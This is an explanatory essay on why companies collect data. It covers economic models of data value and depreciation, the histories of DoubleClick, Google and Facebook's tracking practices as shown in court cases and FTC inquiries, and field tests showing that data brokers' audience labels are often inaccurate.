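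A company at the start of this curve may sensibly sell at a loss, or give its product away, because each sale also brings in data. Farboodi and Veldkamp compare this with Amazon, which lost $2.8 billion in its early years before it became very profitable. In the model, such losses are an investment, though an observer could mistake them for a sign that the company values data above profit. The reason to make this investment weakens as the company learns. For some settings of the model, the loop never outweighs diminishing returns, even at the start.

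Jones and Tonetti's model suggests that the loop adds little to an initial increase in output. Suppose a 1% increase in data raises output by η%. The extra output generates η% more data, which raises output by another η²%, and so on. Together, these rounds multiply the original increase by 1/(1 − η). With their main value of 0.06 for η, the multiplier is 1.064, so the loop adds about 6%. If η were 0.5, the loop would double the increase. The increase would grow without limit only if η reached 1.

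The value of η comes from a guess about the whole economy, and a search engine may depend on data far more than an average company does. The loop would also be stronger in a market where a slightly better product attracts most of the customers. But as long as η is below 1, each round of the loop adds less than the one before, so the loop can speed up accumulation without making it endless.

### Data that goes out of date

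Farboodi and Veldkamp measure a company's stock of knowledge, Ω, by the precision of its forecasts, which is one divided by the expected squared error. If the company learns nothing new for a period, it loses this fraction of its stock:

depreciation rate = 1 − 1/(ρ² + σ²Ω)

Here ρ measures how much present conditions carry over into the next period, and σ² is the variance of new changes. The rate rises with Ω, so companies that know more lose a larger fraction of what they know.

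For example, let ρ and σ² both equal 1. A company whose squared error is 1 today will have a squared error of 2 next period, because new changes add 1. Its precision, which is 1 divided by its squared error, falls by half. A better-informed company's squared error rises from 1/9 to 10/9, so its precision falls by 90%. It is still ahead of the first company, but by much less. Even a company that knew today's conditions perfectly would have a squared error of 1 next period.

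Data about where customers live or what they like may depreciate slowly, while data about orders on a stock exchange depreciates quickly. Faster depreciation reduces the amount of data a company holds but increases the amount it collects. If the records in the worked example went out of date in a tenth of a year, the company would need to replace its stock ten times a year, so maintaining a given stock would cost ten times as much. Its best stock would fall from 10 billion records to about 2.2 billion. But it would collect about 22 billion records a year instead of 10 billion, and its annual spending would rise from $2.5 million to $5.4 million.

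### Competitors and reuse

In the examples so far, better predictions earned a company money that would otherwise have been lost, but they may instead take money from a competitor. Suppose two shops compete for the same customers and have equally good forecasts, and a shop with better forecasts would take $10 million of profit from the other. Each has a reason to buy more data. If both do, their forecasts end up equally good again, and both have paid for data without gaining customers.

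Farboodi and Veldkamp include an extreme case in which every gain from data comes at the expense of other companies. Data then has no social value, yet at given prices each company gathers exactly as much as it would if its gains did not harm the others, because it ignores that harm. Companies therefore gather too much data and produce too much. Their spending on data still has a limit, because a company should not pay more than $10 million for a $10 million advantage. Spending could keep rising only if the amount that companies could take from each other kept rising too.

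Companies can also use data to gain at their customers' expense. If a seller learns that someone would pay $12 for a $10 product, it can charge that person $2 more without producing anything extra. Asriyan and Kohlhas (2026), in *The Macroeconomics of Data*, estimate that better data processing raised the productivity of the US economy by 3.8–4.4% over two decades, but raised people's welfare by only 0.3% in a model economy where companies can tailor prices freely and 1.4% in one where they cannot. They conclude that companies in the first economy probably spend too much on gathering information. A dollar taken from a customer raises *R* as much as a dollar earned from a better product, so both increase the amount of data worth having.

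Unlike most resources, data can be used without being used up. Jones and Tonetti call it "nonrival" because any number of companies could train software on the same million images at the same time. Products within one company can share data in the same way. If ten products each had $1 billion at stake and could all learn equally well from the same records, the company should treat them as one product with $10 billion at stake. It would then hold 46 billion records, compared with 10 billion if it had only one of the products. Veldkamp and Chung note that this may favour larger companies.

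Reusing data could also reduce collection if companies shared it, because they would not each have to gather the same facts. In Jones and Tonetti's model, companies that own data use all of it themselves, more than their customers would like, but sell little of it because a competitor might use it to replace them. Each company therefore learns mainly from its own customers, which limits how much it knows but gives rivals a reason to collect the same information separately.

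### Why people may sell their data too cheaply

The worked example assumed a fixed price per record. If a company has to pay people for their data, in money or free services, the price may fall as it collects more. In *Too Much Data* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2022), this happens because one person's data reveals something about others. Once a platform can guess most of what there is to know about someone from other people's data, that person has little privacy left to protect and will accept a low price.

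In their model, suppose two people value privacy equally and the platform would have to pay $10 for either person's data on its own. If there is no correlation between the two people, it must pay $20 for both. If the correlation is 0.9, it pays about $8.90 in total, which is less than the price of one person's data alone. The platform would then buy their data even if they valued the lost privacy at 2.8 times what the information was worth to the platform. With no correlation, it would buy only if they valued their privacy no more than the platform valued the information.

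This weakens the reason for stopping in the worked example, where the company stopped because the value of another record fell while its price stayed the same. Here the value and the price fall together. The platform pays a person for what their record adds to its knowledge of them, and the record gives the platform at least that much knowledge. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that everyone who values privacy less than the platform values the information ends up sharing, however much the platform already knows from other people.

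Competition between platforms does not correct the low prices, and it can make people worse off. Acemoglu and colleagues propose that an intermediary remove what each person's data reveals about others before a platform receives it. Each person would then have more privacy left to sell, so prices would rise.

The model leaves out the cost of storing and processing data, which does not fall when a record adds little new information. So even a platform that pays users almost nothing would stop collecting data once another record was worth less than it cost to store and process.

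## The record of advertising platforms, from cookies to 2026

The economic models calculate how much data a company should acquire if it knows what the data is worth. Court cases and official inquiries have revealed much about what the large advertising platforms acquired, and a little about the money they expected to make from it. The earliest case concerns DoubleClick, an advertising company that Google later bought.

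### DoubleClick and Abacus

In 2000 DoubleClick supplied ads to more than 11,000 websites and recognised their visitors with third-party cookies. These are identifiers that a company other than the website's owner stores in a person's browser so that it can recognise the same browser on many sites. According to the US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *In re DoubleClick Inc. Privacy Litigation*, a page from a site such as Lycos arrived with blank spaces for the ads and an instruction to contact DoubleClick. The browser then sent its cookie number, and DoubleClick looked up the matching profile, chose an ad and added the new visit to the profile. Each ad therefore produced another record at almost no extra cost. This was an early form of behavioural advertising, which means choosing ads for people based on records of what they did earlier.

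DoubleClick's cookies tracked browsers without identifying the people who used them. In 1999 the company paid more than $1 billion for Abacus Direct, which collected records of catalogue shopping. Abacus had data on over 2.4 billion purchases from 1,100 catalogues, according to Internet News' *Privacy Groups Troubled By DoubleClick-Abacus Deal*. The case study *DoubleClick and Internet Privacy* adds that Abacus held five-year buying histories for 88 million households, with names, addresses and incomes. If DoubleClick could match these households to its cookies, it could use their offline purchases to predict which online ads they would respond to. Shortly after buying Abacus, DoubleClick removed from its privacy policy an assurance that it would not link browsing records to people's identities.

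The plan lasted less than a year. Parker reported in *DoubleClick Drops Controversial Plan* (2000) that DoubleClick faced six lawsuits and inquiries by two state attorneys general and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. Among its customers, the search engine AltaVista decided to track only people who opted in, and the delivery company Kozmo was reportedly trying to end its contract early. In March 2000 DoubleClick's chief executive, Kevin O'Connor, called the plan a mistake and promised not to link names to browsing until government and industry had agreed on privacy standards.

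DoubleClick was still interested in the data. The FTC closed its inquiry in January 2001, concluding that the company did not appear to have combined the two sets of records. Chief Marketer's *An Urge to Merge* reported that a spokesman then said combining them was still part of the company's strategy and that it hoped to have a procedure ready within months. Internet News' *FTC Ends DoubleClick Privacy Investigation* likewise reported plans for a product that relied heavily on Abacus data. Public anger and the threat of legal action therefore explain the retreat better than low value does. DoubleClick eventually sold Abacus at a loss, but the sale is weak evidence of what the combined data would have earned, because the company never carried out the original plan.

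### Google's search logs

Google had search logs before it had a profitable use for them. In its first years, according to *The Discovery of Behavioral Surplus*, it stored them haphazardly and mostly ignored them, until an engineer, Amit Patel, noticed how much they revealed about users. After technology shares crashed in 2000, Google shifted from using the logs to improve search to using them to match ads, a change Zuboff attributes to pressure from investors. Its advertising team had only seven people at the time.

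By 2002 Google was using its logs to predict clicks in its ad auctions. Its revenue rose from about $86 million in 2001 to about $440 million in 2002. Better click predictions probably contributed, but Google also began charging by the click that year and won a contract to supply ads to AOL, then a large internet provider. The revenue figures do not show how much each change added.

In 2003 three Google computer scientists applied for a patent on building profiles of individual users for advertising. The profiles could include the websites a person visited, the ads they had seen and the purchases they made afterwards. The inventors complained that such information was often missing, sometimes because people wanted privacy, and proposed to infer it from other behaviour. Zuboff treats the patent as evidence that Google had decided to take whatever data it could find, but a patent only describes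 what a company could do. Google's *Making ads more interesting* (2009) says the company had until then chosen ads mainly by what people were interested in at that moment, for example when they searched for a digital camera. If that is accurate, Google left much of the patent's method unused for years.

### From browsers to named people

In 2009, Google announced what it called interest-based advertising, which used a new source of data: the pages each browser visited on YouTube and on the many websites that carried Google's ads. Google had not used tracking cookies on that network before, according to Saylor Academy's *Profiling and Privacy*, and it began by sorting browsers into 30 broad interests and 600 narrower ones. Google wanted to predict which ads would appeal to someone when the page itself gave no clue, as with an article about a North Korean nuclear test.

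Google's stated reasons were that users would get more useful ads, that advertisers and websites had been asking for the product "for a long time", and that many other companies already offered it. Google's *Driving monetization with ads that reach the right audience* (2009) told website owners that the change should bring them more revenue. Neither announcement included an estimate of the increase.

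Google had by then bought DoubleClick. According to the FTC's *Statement of Federal Trade Commission Concerning Google/DoubleClick* (2007), the commissioners voted 4–1 to close their investigation of the purchase. DoubleClick had promised not to combine people's browsing records with their identities without their explicit consent, and Google kept that promise. In 2012 Google changed its privacy policy so that it could combine data about a person's activity on different Google products, such as Gmail and search, which it said would make the products simpler and more intuitive. The combined data could also help Google use a person's searches to predict which ads they would want to see on YouTube. But the DoubleClick records stayed separate, according to ProPublica's *Google Has Quietly Dropped Ban on Personally Identifiable Web Tracking*.

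In June 2016, in a project internally named Narnia 2.0, Google also began storing people's activity on other companies' sites and apps in their Google accounts, if they agreed. The best account of the project is the Federal Court of Australia's *Australian Competition and Consumer Commission v Google LLC (No 2)* (2022). Before the change, a cookie on someone's office computer could not affect the ads on their home computer. Afterwards, with the person's agreement, Google could use the whole account to choose ads on any device where they had signed in. It could also tell more often whether an ad on a phone had led to a purchase on a laptop. In its submission *Google Privacy Policy Updates*, Oracle, a Google competitor, called tracking such purchases a critical part of Google's advertising business.

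In public, Google said that it was adapting to the "smartphone revolution". Its internal documents were more explicit about money. From them, the Australian judge concluded that Google saw significant commercial value in combining the data, regarded DoubleClick's old promise as a constraint, and expected users' consent to raise its advertising revenue significantly. The judgment gives no amount. An internal Google presentation on automated ad sales, published by the US Justice Department, estimates the extra revenue from using data from Google's own sites to offer targeting that no competitor could. The scan is poor, but the figure appears to be $5 billion. It is a forecast for the whole strategy, so it does not measure what Narnia 2.0 earned.

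Google tested versions of its consent request in four countries, and one document gave the aim as "Maximise conversion", meaning to get as many users as possible to agree. The Australian regulator, the ACCC, argued that the final version misled users, but the judge disagreed and found that Google had also wanted their consent to be informed. Google turned the feature on by default for new accounts.

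Narnia 2.0 made Google's existing records more valuable by connecting them. Even if more browsing records alone would barely have improved predictions by 2016, Google could still have gained a great deal from learning which browsers belonged to the same person. It kept its promise not to do this for about eight years after taking over DoubleClick, even though breaking it would have been profitable.

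### Facebook, phones and location

Facebook, renamed Meta in 2021, knew who most of its users were because they signed up with their real names, but it needed more information about what they did elsewhere. In 2014 it announced that it would track them on other websites that displayed its "Like" and "Share" buttons, even if they never clicked one. Facebook also gave advertisers a pixel, a small piece of code for their own websites that reported what visitors looked at and bought.

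Such records of what people do on other companies' sites and apps are called offsite data. They helped Facebook predict purchases as well as clicks, because the pixel showed whether a person who had seen an ad later bought the product. Advertisers could also upload lists of their customers, and Facebook would look for similar users. From 2013, Facebook offered advertisers categories built from data brokers' files, which let them target people by offline purchases, among other things. Data brokers collect and sell information about people they have no direct dealings with. The head of Acxiom, a broker that sold combined online and offline data, described the combination as ten years of ad targeting "on steroids".

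Facebook's revenue grew quickly throughout this period, but so did its number of users and the time they spent on their phones. Its financial statements cannot show how much of the revenue growth came from data gathered through buttons and pixels or obtained from brokers.

Phones added data on what people did in apps and where they were. Apps that carried Google's ads could report people's activity using an identifier for the phone in place of a cookie. Location data helped to predict whether people would respond to an ad for a nearby restaurant and to check whether they went there afterwards. An Australian court found in 2021 that Google had misled some Android users by suggesting that a setting called Location History was the only one that controlled whether it kept their location. A second setting, on by default, also allowed it to do so. Google had to pay A$60 million (Webb, Hayes and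 Norton, 2022, *What's your data worth*). The case shows that Google kept collecting location data from people who may have thought they had switched it off, but not how much that data added to its revenue.

### What nine companies held in 2019 and 2020

The widest official survey is the FTC's *A Look Behind the Screens* (2024). The agency ordered nine social media and video companies, including Amazon, Facebook, YouTube and TikTok's owner, ByteDance, to describe their practices from 2019 and 2020. Most of those that sold advertising bought data from brokers or similar sources. Several used information about people's devices and internet connections to target ads, and at least one recorded what people typed inside its app, which it said helped detect fraud.

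When the FTC asked companies which characteristics of their users they tracked, some could not say. Companies that relied on their own data could usually provide a list, but those that also received outside data sent either broad categories or spreadsheets with thousands of entries. FTC staff suspected that some of the vague answers were deliberate.

All nine companies said they limited data collection to what they needed, but the FTC found that some would collect almost any data if they could name a business purpose. Some also kept data for as long as they had such a purpose, with no fixed end date. Most did not automatically delete abandoned accounts.

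The FTC blames the firms' business model for their extensive data collection. In the preface, Samuel Levine, who led its consumer protection bureau, writes that this model "varies little across these nine firms". But the body of the report says that a few of them had no advertising revenue and relied on subscriptions or other sales. The FTC also makes the more cautious claim that selling ads "can provide an incentive" to compile extensive information. All the commissioners voted to publish the report, but two partly dissented, and Mintz (2024) notes their concern that it favoured regulation of AI.

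### The record up to 2026

The platforms have since lost some data and found new sources. In 2021 Apple began requiring apps to ask iPhone users for permission before tracking them, which cut off some of the data Facebook collected outside its own services. Google abandoned its plan to remove third-party cookies from its Chrome browser. In October 2025 Meta announced that it would use people's conversations with its AI assistant to personalise ads in most countries.

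By mid-2026 Meta was also asking advertisers for information about their own businesses. According to AdExchanger's *Meta Hones Its AI-Based Campaign Steering For Brands That Share More Data*, an advertiser that tells Meta the profit margin on each product can have the system aim for profit instead of total sales. If a $20 item earns more profit than a $30 one, Meta can look for people likely to buy the cheaper item. Advertisers can also report events such as a customer's first purchase. This is new information about what a purchase is worth, and Meta can use it without learning anything more about the customer.

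Meta reported that advertisers who tried a related tool got an average of 46% more purchases or other results caused by their ads. But that tool uses data from thousands of past campaigns, so the figure measures the benefit of a new method, not the value of the profit margins.

### When the platforms cut back

Google once kept its search logs indefinitely. In 2007, under pressure from European regulators, it promised to anonymise them after 18 to 24 months, and in 2008 it cut the period for IP addresses to nine months. Yahoo then promised to anonymise its logs within 90 days. eWeek's *Google Launches Interest-Based Advertising* says Yahoo did this "not to be outdone", so competition may sometimes reduce how long companies keep data. In 2011, however, Yahoo returned to keeping search logs for 18 months, saying that its business and its competitors had changed. Apparently it had come to see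 the 90-day limit as a disadvantage. The value of old logs also depends on how they are used. One of Google's systems for ranking search results, for example, later learned from only the most recent 13 months of clicks.

Google's decision to stop scanning Gmail for advertising is the most likely case of a platform giving up data that had little value to it. From 2004 Google had used the text of people's emails to choose the ads they saw in Gmail. In October 2016 it told reporters that it did not use keywords from Gmail to target ads on other websites, according to Common Dreams (2016). In June 2017 it announced that it would stop using emails to personalise ads altogether. It said this would bring the free service into line with the paid version for businesses, which already worked this way.

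Google had good commercial reasons to stop scanning Gmail for ads. Companies considering paying for Gmail worried about the scanning, which had also led to lawsuits. Google could still choose ads based on searches, videos and browsing, which it had connected to people's accounts the year before. An email about a holiday probably adds little if Google already knows that the person has searched for flights. But the company never published a test of what the emails added, so it may have given up valuable data to sell more subscriptions.

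Facebook announced in March 2018 that it would close its ad-targeting categories based on data from brokers within six months, saying this would improve people's privacy. The announcement came less than two weeks after newspapers revealed that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users, and two months before a strict European privacy law took effect. Public anger best explains the timing. Advertisers could still upload their own customer lists, including information bought from brokers if they had the right to use it, so some of the same data could still reach Facebook.

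In December 2023 Google said it would move Location History records from its own servers to people's phones and reduce the default storage period from 18 months to three. Google presented this as a privacy measure, but it also relieved the company of a legal burden, since police had been using court orders to make it search these records for everyone who had been near a crime. Google could still collect location data through other services.

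AdExchanger's *Trawling The Google Trial Exhibits For Privacy-Related Tidbits* reports that Google's spending on privacy initiatives rose from $36 million in 2017 to $182 million in 2022, or from about 0.03% to 0.06% of its revenue. The revenue Google gave up by not using data would be a better measure of restraint, but the trial exhibit does not include it.

### Other reasons to keep data

The revenue explanation is strongest for Narnia 2.0, because Google's own documents connected the data to advertising revenue before the company acted. The purchase of broker data also fits this explanation, since a company might keep its own logs out of habit but is less likely to pay for someone else's without expecting something in return.

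Google's engineers kept logs before the company had a way to profit from them, so click prediction cannot have been the original reason. Cheap storage and habit explain those early logs better. They may also explain why companies in the FTC's survey kept abandoned accounts, although a company might keep an account simply because its owner could come back. But cheap storage and habit do not explain which data the companies chose to record. Most of the nine companies did not record when people changed their privacy settings, although they tracked many other actions in detail. Some began to record privacy requests in 2020 only because of a new California law. Companies that kept everything out of habit would probably have recorded these changes and requests already.

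Companies may also keep data because it could become useful later. Google's search logs did, which gave other companies a good reason to do the same. The motive is still revenue, but the data doesn't have to improve any current prediction. A company can justify keeping it as long as storage costs less than the expected value of future uses. Better evidence for this motive would be records of managers discussing possible future uses when they decided not to delete data.

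In its lawsuit over advertising technology, the US Justice Department argued that Google's data helped the company shut out competitors, and said the joined data was "invaluable" for building and maintaining Google's monopoly, according to Digiday's *From ‘Jedi Blue’ to ‘Banksy’*. Google's estimate of what it could earn from targeting that nobody else could offer is consistent with that argument. It is equally consistent with the prediction motive, because data that improves a company's forecasts is worth more if its competitors lack it.

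A decision that hurt competitors without improving Google's own predictions would be a clearer sign that Google intended to block them. In 2018 Google removed DoubleClick's user identifiers from the logs it gave to advertisers, making it harder for them to measure their ads without Google. An opinion article in The Current, a publication owned by a competing ad company, presents this as part of a strategy to cripple rivals. The change added nothing to Google's own data, so a need for better predictions cannot explain it. However, Google said that the new European privacy law required the change, and the law does restrict sharing such identifiers.

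### What the history cannot settle

No company in the documented retreats said it had stopped collecting a source of data because tests showed that it added nothing. Such a case would count against Zuboff's theory, but the lack of one is only weak evidence for it. A company that stops collecting useless data has no reason to tell anyone, and no regulator would investigate. Internal documents also tend to become public through lawsuits over data that companies did collect, so the record contains few of the projects that managers rejected.

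The documents also mostly describe what managers expected to earn. Google's executives may have been too optimistic about Narnia 2.0, and Google's revenue would probably have grown without the project. Even an accurate figure would measure only the value of joining two huge collections. It would not show whether Google could have earned almost as much with half the records in each.

The FTC's survey does not allow a comparison of companies with and without advertising, which could show whether seeking advertising revenue leads companies to collect more data. Some companies seemed to collect only what they needed to run their services, but the FTC kept their names and business models confidential. The companies without advertising also earned much less in total, so if they did collect less data, their smaller size could be the reason.

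## The record of data brokers

Data brokers sell data, or labels derived from it, whereas advertising platforms mostly keep their data and sell the use of it. Anyone with a few hundred dollars and a list of people whose details they already know can therefore test a broker's product. These tests let outsiders learn much more about the quality of brokers' data than they can about the quality of a platform's records.

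### How a broker works

The FTC's *Data Brokers* (2014) is the fullest description of the business. For the report, the agency ordered nine companies to explain their practices. The companies took property, court and voting records from governments, copied public web pages, and bought purchase histories and customer lists from shops, magazine publishers and websites. Most of their data came from other brokers. Seven of the nine traded data with each other, and one used twenty sources for contact details alone.

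The broker then has to decide which records belong to the same person. Some of the nine brokers required a strict match on name and address. Others accepted close matches, so a record about Jane Doe could end up in the file of a Jane Dae at the same address.

Next, the broker sorts people into groups called segments. Some segments follow a simple rule. "Soccer Moms" might include all women aged 21 to 45 who have children and bought sporting goods in the last two years. Other segments rely on a model, so the broker has a prediction objective of its own. For example, the broker takes people who recently bought camping gear, works out what else they have in common, and labels everyone who shares those traits as a likely buyer.

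To use a segment built from offline records for online ads, a broker must find the browsers of the people in it, a step the industry calls "onboarding". The broker buys a list of registered users from a website and compares it with the segment. When someone on both lists logs in, the website alerts the broker, which stores a cookie containing the segment labels in that person's browser. Advertisers can then reach that browser on other sites.

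Data brokers charge low prices per person. *Measuring Biases in a Data Broker's Coverage* (Kaplan, Mislove and Sapieżyński, 2022) reports that until April 2021 the credit bureau Experian ran a website where marketers could upload a list of names and addresses and buy facts about each person. Prices ranged from $0.007 to more than $0.20 a record, depending on the fact, with a minimum order of $500. Experian could sell the same fact repeatedly.

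### From credit files to phone locations

By 1970, companies that sold information about borrowers were common enough for Congress to regulate them. The Fair Credit Reporting Act gave Americans the right to see and correct files that affect decisions about credit, jobs, insurance or housing. The act generally does not cover data sold for marketing, and the trade in that data grew with few restrictions. It included Abacus, the catalogue database that DoubleClick bought in 1999.

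By 2014 the marketing company Acxiom had information on 700 million people worldwide and more than 3,000 data segments for nearly every US consumer. Datalogix had data on over $1 trillion of purchases, and eBureau was adding more than three billion records a month. The FTC attributed the growth to new online sources, better analysis and cheaper storage.

The nine data brokers earned little from these enormous collections. The products that the FTC examined brought in about $426 million in 2012, when Google's revenue was around $50 billion. Marketing accounted for $196 million of the $426 million, identity checks and fraud detection for $178 million, and people-search websites for $53 million.

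Smartphones added another kind of data. Sherman (2021), in *Data Brokers and Sensitive Data on U.S. Individuals*, examined ten major brokers and found companies openly advertising data on Americans' political beliefs and whereabouts, including real-time locations. Duke University's *Response to CFPB RFI on Data Brokers* (2023) describes datasets for sale about people with cancer, gambling addicts and families in debt. This expansion resembles the search for new kinds of data that Zuboff predicted, but a broker can also profit from a new kind of record because a new customer wants it, even if the older kinds are still improving forecasts.

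### What a broker gains from one more record

A data broker loses money from bad predictions only if its customers notice them, unlike a search engine, which loses money when it badly predicts clicks on its own ads.

Suppose a broker is 90% sure that each of a million browsers belongs to a man, and has no information about the owners of another million. If it labels only the first million as men, 90% of its labels will be right. Labeling all two million as men would lower that to about 70% but double the number of browsers it can sell. Brokers usually charge advertisers a fixed fee for each thousand ads shown to a segment, so the larger segment could earn up to twice as much. The broker's revenue depends on how many browsers it can label, and accuracy matters only as far as customers can check it.

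Arielle Garcia, a former chief privacy officer at the advertising agency UM Worldwide, told The Record that the industry's errors come partly from an "incentive structure issue". Garcia requested her own file and found that a large broker had classified her as a Southeast Asian single mother of two. She is married and has no children or Asian ancestry.

Brokers have some reason to care about quality. Several told the FTC that customers may leave a broker whose data is worse than a competitor's. Several also tested data from a new source before using it, partly to check that the source covered enough people. A source with 100 "Soccer Moms" instead of 10,000, for example, might fail.

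Brokers also acquired data they had no use for. Some sources sold only fixed bundles, so a broker that wanted two facts about each person might have to buy thirty, and might or might not find a use for the rest. A large stock of data can therefore be a side effect of how sellers package it.

Some of the nine brokers kept everything indefinitely unless a contract forbade it. How fast a record loses value depends on who is buying it. A bank can check a customer's identity by asking about a former address, and a dead person's file helps to catch someone using that person's Social Security number. A former address is nearly worthless, though, to a company mailing catalogues.

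### Testing what brokers sell

The most thorough test of brokers' labels is *How Effective Is Third-Party Consumer Profiling And Audience Delivery?* (Neumann, Tucker and Whitfield, 2019), which covers more than 90 audiences from 19 brokers in three field studies.

In the first, they asked six ad-buying platforms to show a charity's ad to Australian men aged 25 to 54. The platforms chose the websites and the brokers' data themselves, and the measurement company Nielsen checked who saw the ads. On average, 59% of the ads reached the right group, ranging from 40% to 72%. Ads shown at random would have reached it about 26.5% of the time, so targeting made an ad 2.23 times as likely to reach the right group.

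That result could have come from the platforms' skill in choosing websites, so the second study compared the brokers' labels directly with what members of a survey panel had said about themselves. For men aged 25 to 54, the labels were right only 24.4% of the time, slightly less often than chance. For most brokers the researchers could check only men aged 25 to 44, which probably makes the brokers look somewhat worse than they were, because a narrower group is harder to identify correctly.

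The third study repeated the method for people's interests. The table gives the average results for single characteristics in the last two studies.

| Audience | Brokers tested | Labels that were correct | Share of the population | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 14 | 42.3% | 50% | 0.85 |
| Aged 18–24 | 6 | 10.7% | 10% | 1.07 |
| Aged 25–34 | 9 | 25.7% | 18% | 1.43 |
| Aged 35–44 | 10 | 32.0% | 18% | 1.77 |
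| Interested in sports | 14 | 87.4% | 67% | 1.30 |
| Interested in fitness | 8 | 82.1% | 48% | 1.71 |
| Interested in travel | 16 | 72.8% | 56% | 1.30 |

The best broker identified gender correctly 62.7% of the time and the worst 25.7%, although gender should be one of the easiest things to guess. Shared devices explain some of the errors. Accuracy averaged 51.4% in households without children and 37.2% in those with children, where more people are likely to use the same computer.

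The comparison with chance is rougher than it looks in the table. The 50% figure for men comes from the general population. If the panel contained more women than men, random labels would also have been right less than half the time. The interest figures may make the brokers look better against chance than they were. Anyone who wanted to travel even once counted as interested in travel, but the 56% is the share of Australians with a passport. Many people without a passport would like to travel, so a random label would probably have been right more than 56% of the time.

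Neumann and colleagues also calculated when targeting was worth its cost. A thousand ordinary banner ads cost an advertiser $1.67 without targeting and $4.20 with it. The broker's data accounted for $1.33 of the $4.20, almost as much as the $1.36 that went to the website showing the ads. Dividing each total by the share of ads that reached the right people in the first study gives the cost of a thousand ads that reach them.

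| Type of ad | Without targeting | With targeting |
|---|---|---|
| Banner | $6.30 | $7.12 |
| Video | $45.21 | $32.03 |

Targeting data was worth buying for video ads but not for banners, because it cost $1.33 either way and a wasted video ad cost far more than a wasted banner. Whether a forecast is worth buying can therefore depend on how much the customer loses on each wasted ad.

Even the video result depends on the platforms' help. The brokers' labels alone identified men aged 25 to 54 no better than chance, so they aren't worth buying at any price. Yet one industry estimate put US spending on outside data and related targeting services at $19.2 billion. Companies that buy data presumably expect to gain from it, but these tests show that they can be wrong, and that a market can persist for records with little or no predictive value.

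### Rare audiences and missing people

None of five leading brokers significantly outperformed random targeting for a rarer group, where random ads waste more money. The test was a US campaign for a large technology company, which ran from September 2019 to April 2020 and targeted people who help choose their employer's computer equipment and software. Researchers surveyed people from each broker's segment along with random visitors to the same sites and apps. Among the random visitors, 16.0% had some responsibility for such purchases. Two brokers sold lists of named people, of whom 18.2% and 16.1% qualified, which was not a statistically significant improvement. The other three inferred people's jobs from online behaviour, and between 9.4% and 11.0% of the people in their segments qualified.

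When the researchers looked up about 1,350 people from the named lists, roughly two-thirds appeared to work for the listed company, but only about 17% had the listed job title. The researchers also tested the services that match such lists to browsers. They uploaded 100,000 profiles after removing the addresses and phone numbers and changing the emails so that the profiles should have matched nobody. Google and Facebook reported matches for less than 1% of the altered profiles. One specialist service reported matches for 74.0% of them, compared with 75.2% of the genuine profiles.

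A longer list would correct neither fault. Fresher records would help with the first, and stricter matching with the second.

Data brokers often have no prediction to sell for a given person. Tucker (2023), in *Algorithmic exclusion*, returned to the panel from the 2019 study, which had about 35,000 members. Eight of the 14 brokers had a prediction for fewer than 600 of them. The broker with the widest coverage had one for 14,342, but its gender labels were no more accurate than usual. They were right only 42.4% of the time, almost exactly the average across brokers.

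More data about each person does seem to improve brokers' profiles. *Data Deserts and Black Boxes* (Neumann, Tucker and colleagues, 2024) examines whom brokers profile well. Sapiezynski (2024), a co-author, reports in a summary of that work five field tests with 15 brokers. Better-off people were more likely to have a profile, and their profiles were more likely to be right. The researchers linked this to the time people spent online and the number of devices they owned. Differences between brokers' methods explained almost none of the variation in accuracy.

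Offline records have similar gaps. Kaplan and colleagues sent Experian the names and addresses of 35,720 voters in North Carolina, bought their ages for about $518 and compared those ages with the voting register. Experian gave the right age, to within a year, for 64% of white voters and 51% of Hispanic voters. It could not find 18% of white voters and 27% of Hispanic voters.

An extra record about someone with few digital traces may therefore be worth more than another about someone already well documented. The comparison does not prove this, because poorer people differ in other ways that make them hard to profile. Tucker notes that the poorest US households move often, so an address links their records poorly. Still, the comparison suggests that brokers could have run out of useful things to learn about some people while knowing almost nothing about others.

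### The fall of Oracle's advertising business

Oracle, the business software company, was once the most prominent seller of advertising data. It bought Datalogix and BlueKai, a marketplace for audience segments, then spent $1.3 billion on Moat, which measures ads, and Grapeshot, which matches ads to the content of a page. Press reports put its 2022 advertising revenue at more than $2 billion, but *Inside The Fall Of Oracle’s Advertising Business*, in the trade publication AdExchanger, cites people who put even the peak at a little over $1 billion. Advertising revenue was about $300 million in fiscal 2024. In June 2024, Oracle told investors it was leaving the business, and it set the end of September as the closing date.

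Three former employees independently described Facebook's decision to drop brokers' data in 2018 as "the end of the gravy train". The decision must have hurt the business, but it cannot explain the whole decline. Between 2018 and 2020, Oracle's managers were pushing to reach $1 billion in annual revenue, so revenue probably peaked after Facebook's decision.

Privacy law did lasting damage to Oracle's advertising data business. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect in 2018, and Oracle withdrew its AddThis data business from Europe the next year, then closed it everywhere in 2023. The law also threatened the rest of the company. AdExchanger's sources feared a fine of several billion dollars, many times the advertising unit's annual earnings. The unit brought in less than 1% of Oracle's revenue, but it put a much larger investment at risk. Oracle agreed in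 2021 to pay $28 billion for the health records company Cerner, and a former employee said that many healthcare partners assumed their data would end up in the advertising marketplace.

Some former employees blamed management. One said the unit could not afford the best data suppliers, although outsiders assumed it had "Oracle money". It also employed hundreds of people to maintain its connections with other companies' systems, a cost that became harder to justify as sales fell.

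Inaccurate data is the hardest explanation to assess. The employees did not mention it, and the accuracy studies did not name the brokers. Around the time of the announcement, Oracle apparently looked for a buyer for Datalogix and BlueKai, its two main collections of consumer data, and found none. That could mean the data was worth little, but Oracle seems to have made only a hurried search, and a buyer would also have taken on the legal risk.

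Legal risk and lost access to platforms therefore explain the closure better than saturation does, so under the three tests, costs and law stopped Oracle. But Oracle could abandon the data easily because advertising was a sideline. A company that sold nothing else would have feared the same fine just as much, but it would have had to shut down to leave the business.

### New rules and old buyers

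In 2014 the FTC asked Congress to consider a central website where people could find brokers and opt out of their products. Congress did not create one, and the agency later relied on its general powers against unfair practices. It sued the location broker Kochava in 2022. In 2024 it announced settlements with X-Mode, InMarket, Gravy Analytics and Mobilewalla that restricted their use or sale of location data. According to the FTC's complaint, Mobilewalla received people's locations by taking part in ad auctions and kept the information even when it lost, so it could build up records without paying for the ads.

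In December 2024 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed a broader rule. It would have treated brokers that sell information such as income or credit scores as credit reporting companies, which would have limited who could buy that information. Under new leadership, the bureau withdrew the proposal in May 2025.

California built the kind of central system that the FTC had wanted. Under its Delete Act of 2023, residents can send a single deletion request to every registered broker. The state opened the system in January 2026 and required brokers to start processing requests that August and to check for new ones at least every 45 days. A broker must also keep deleting new data about anyone who has asked, so it can't restore the records by buying them again. The law exempts data covered by federal credit-reporting rules.

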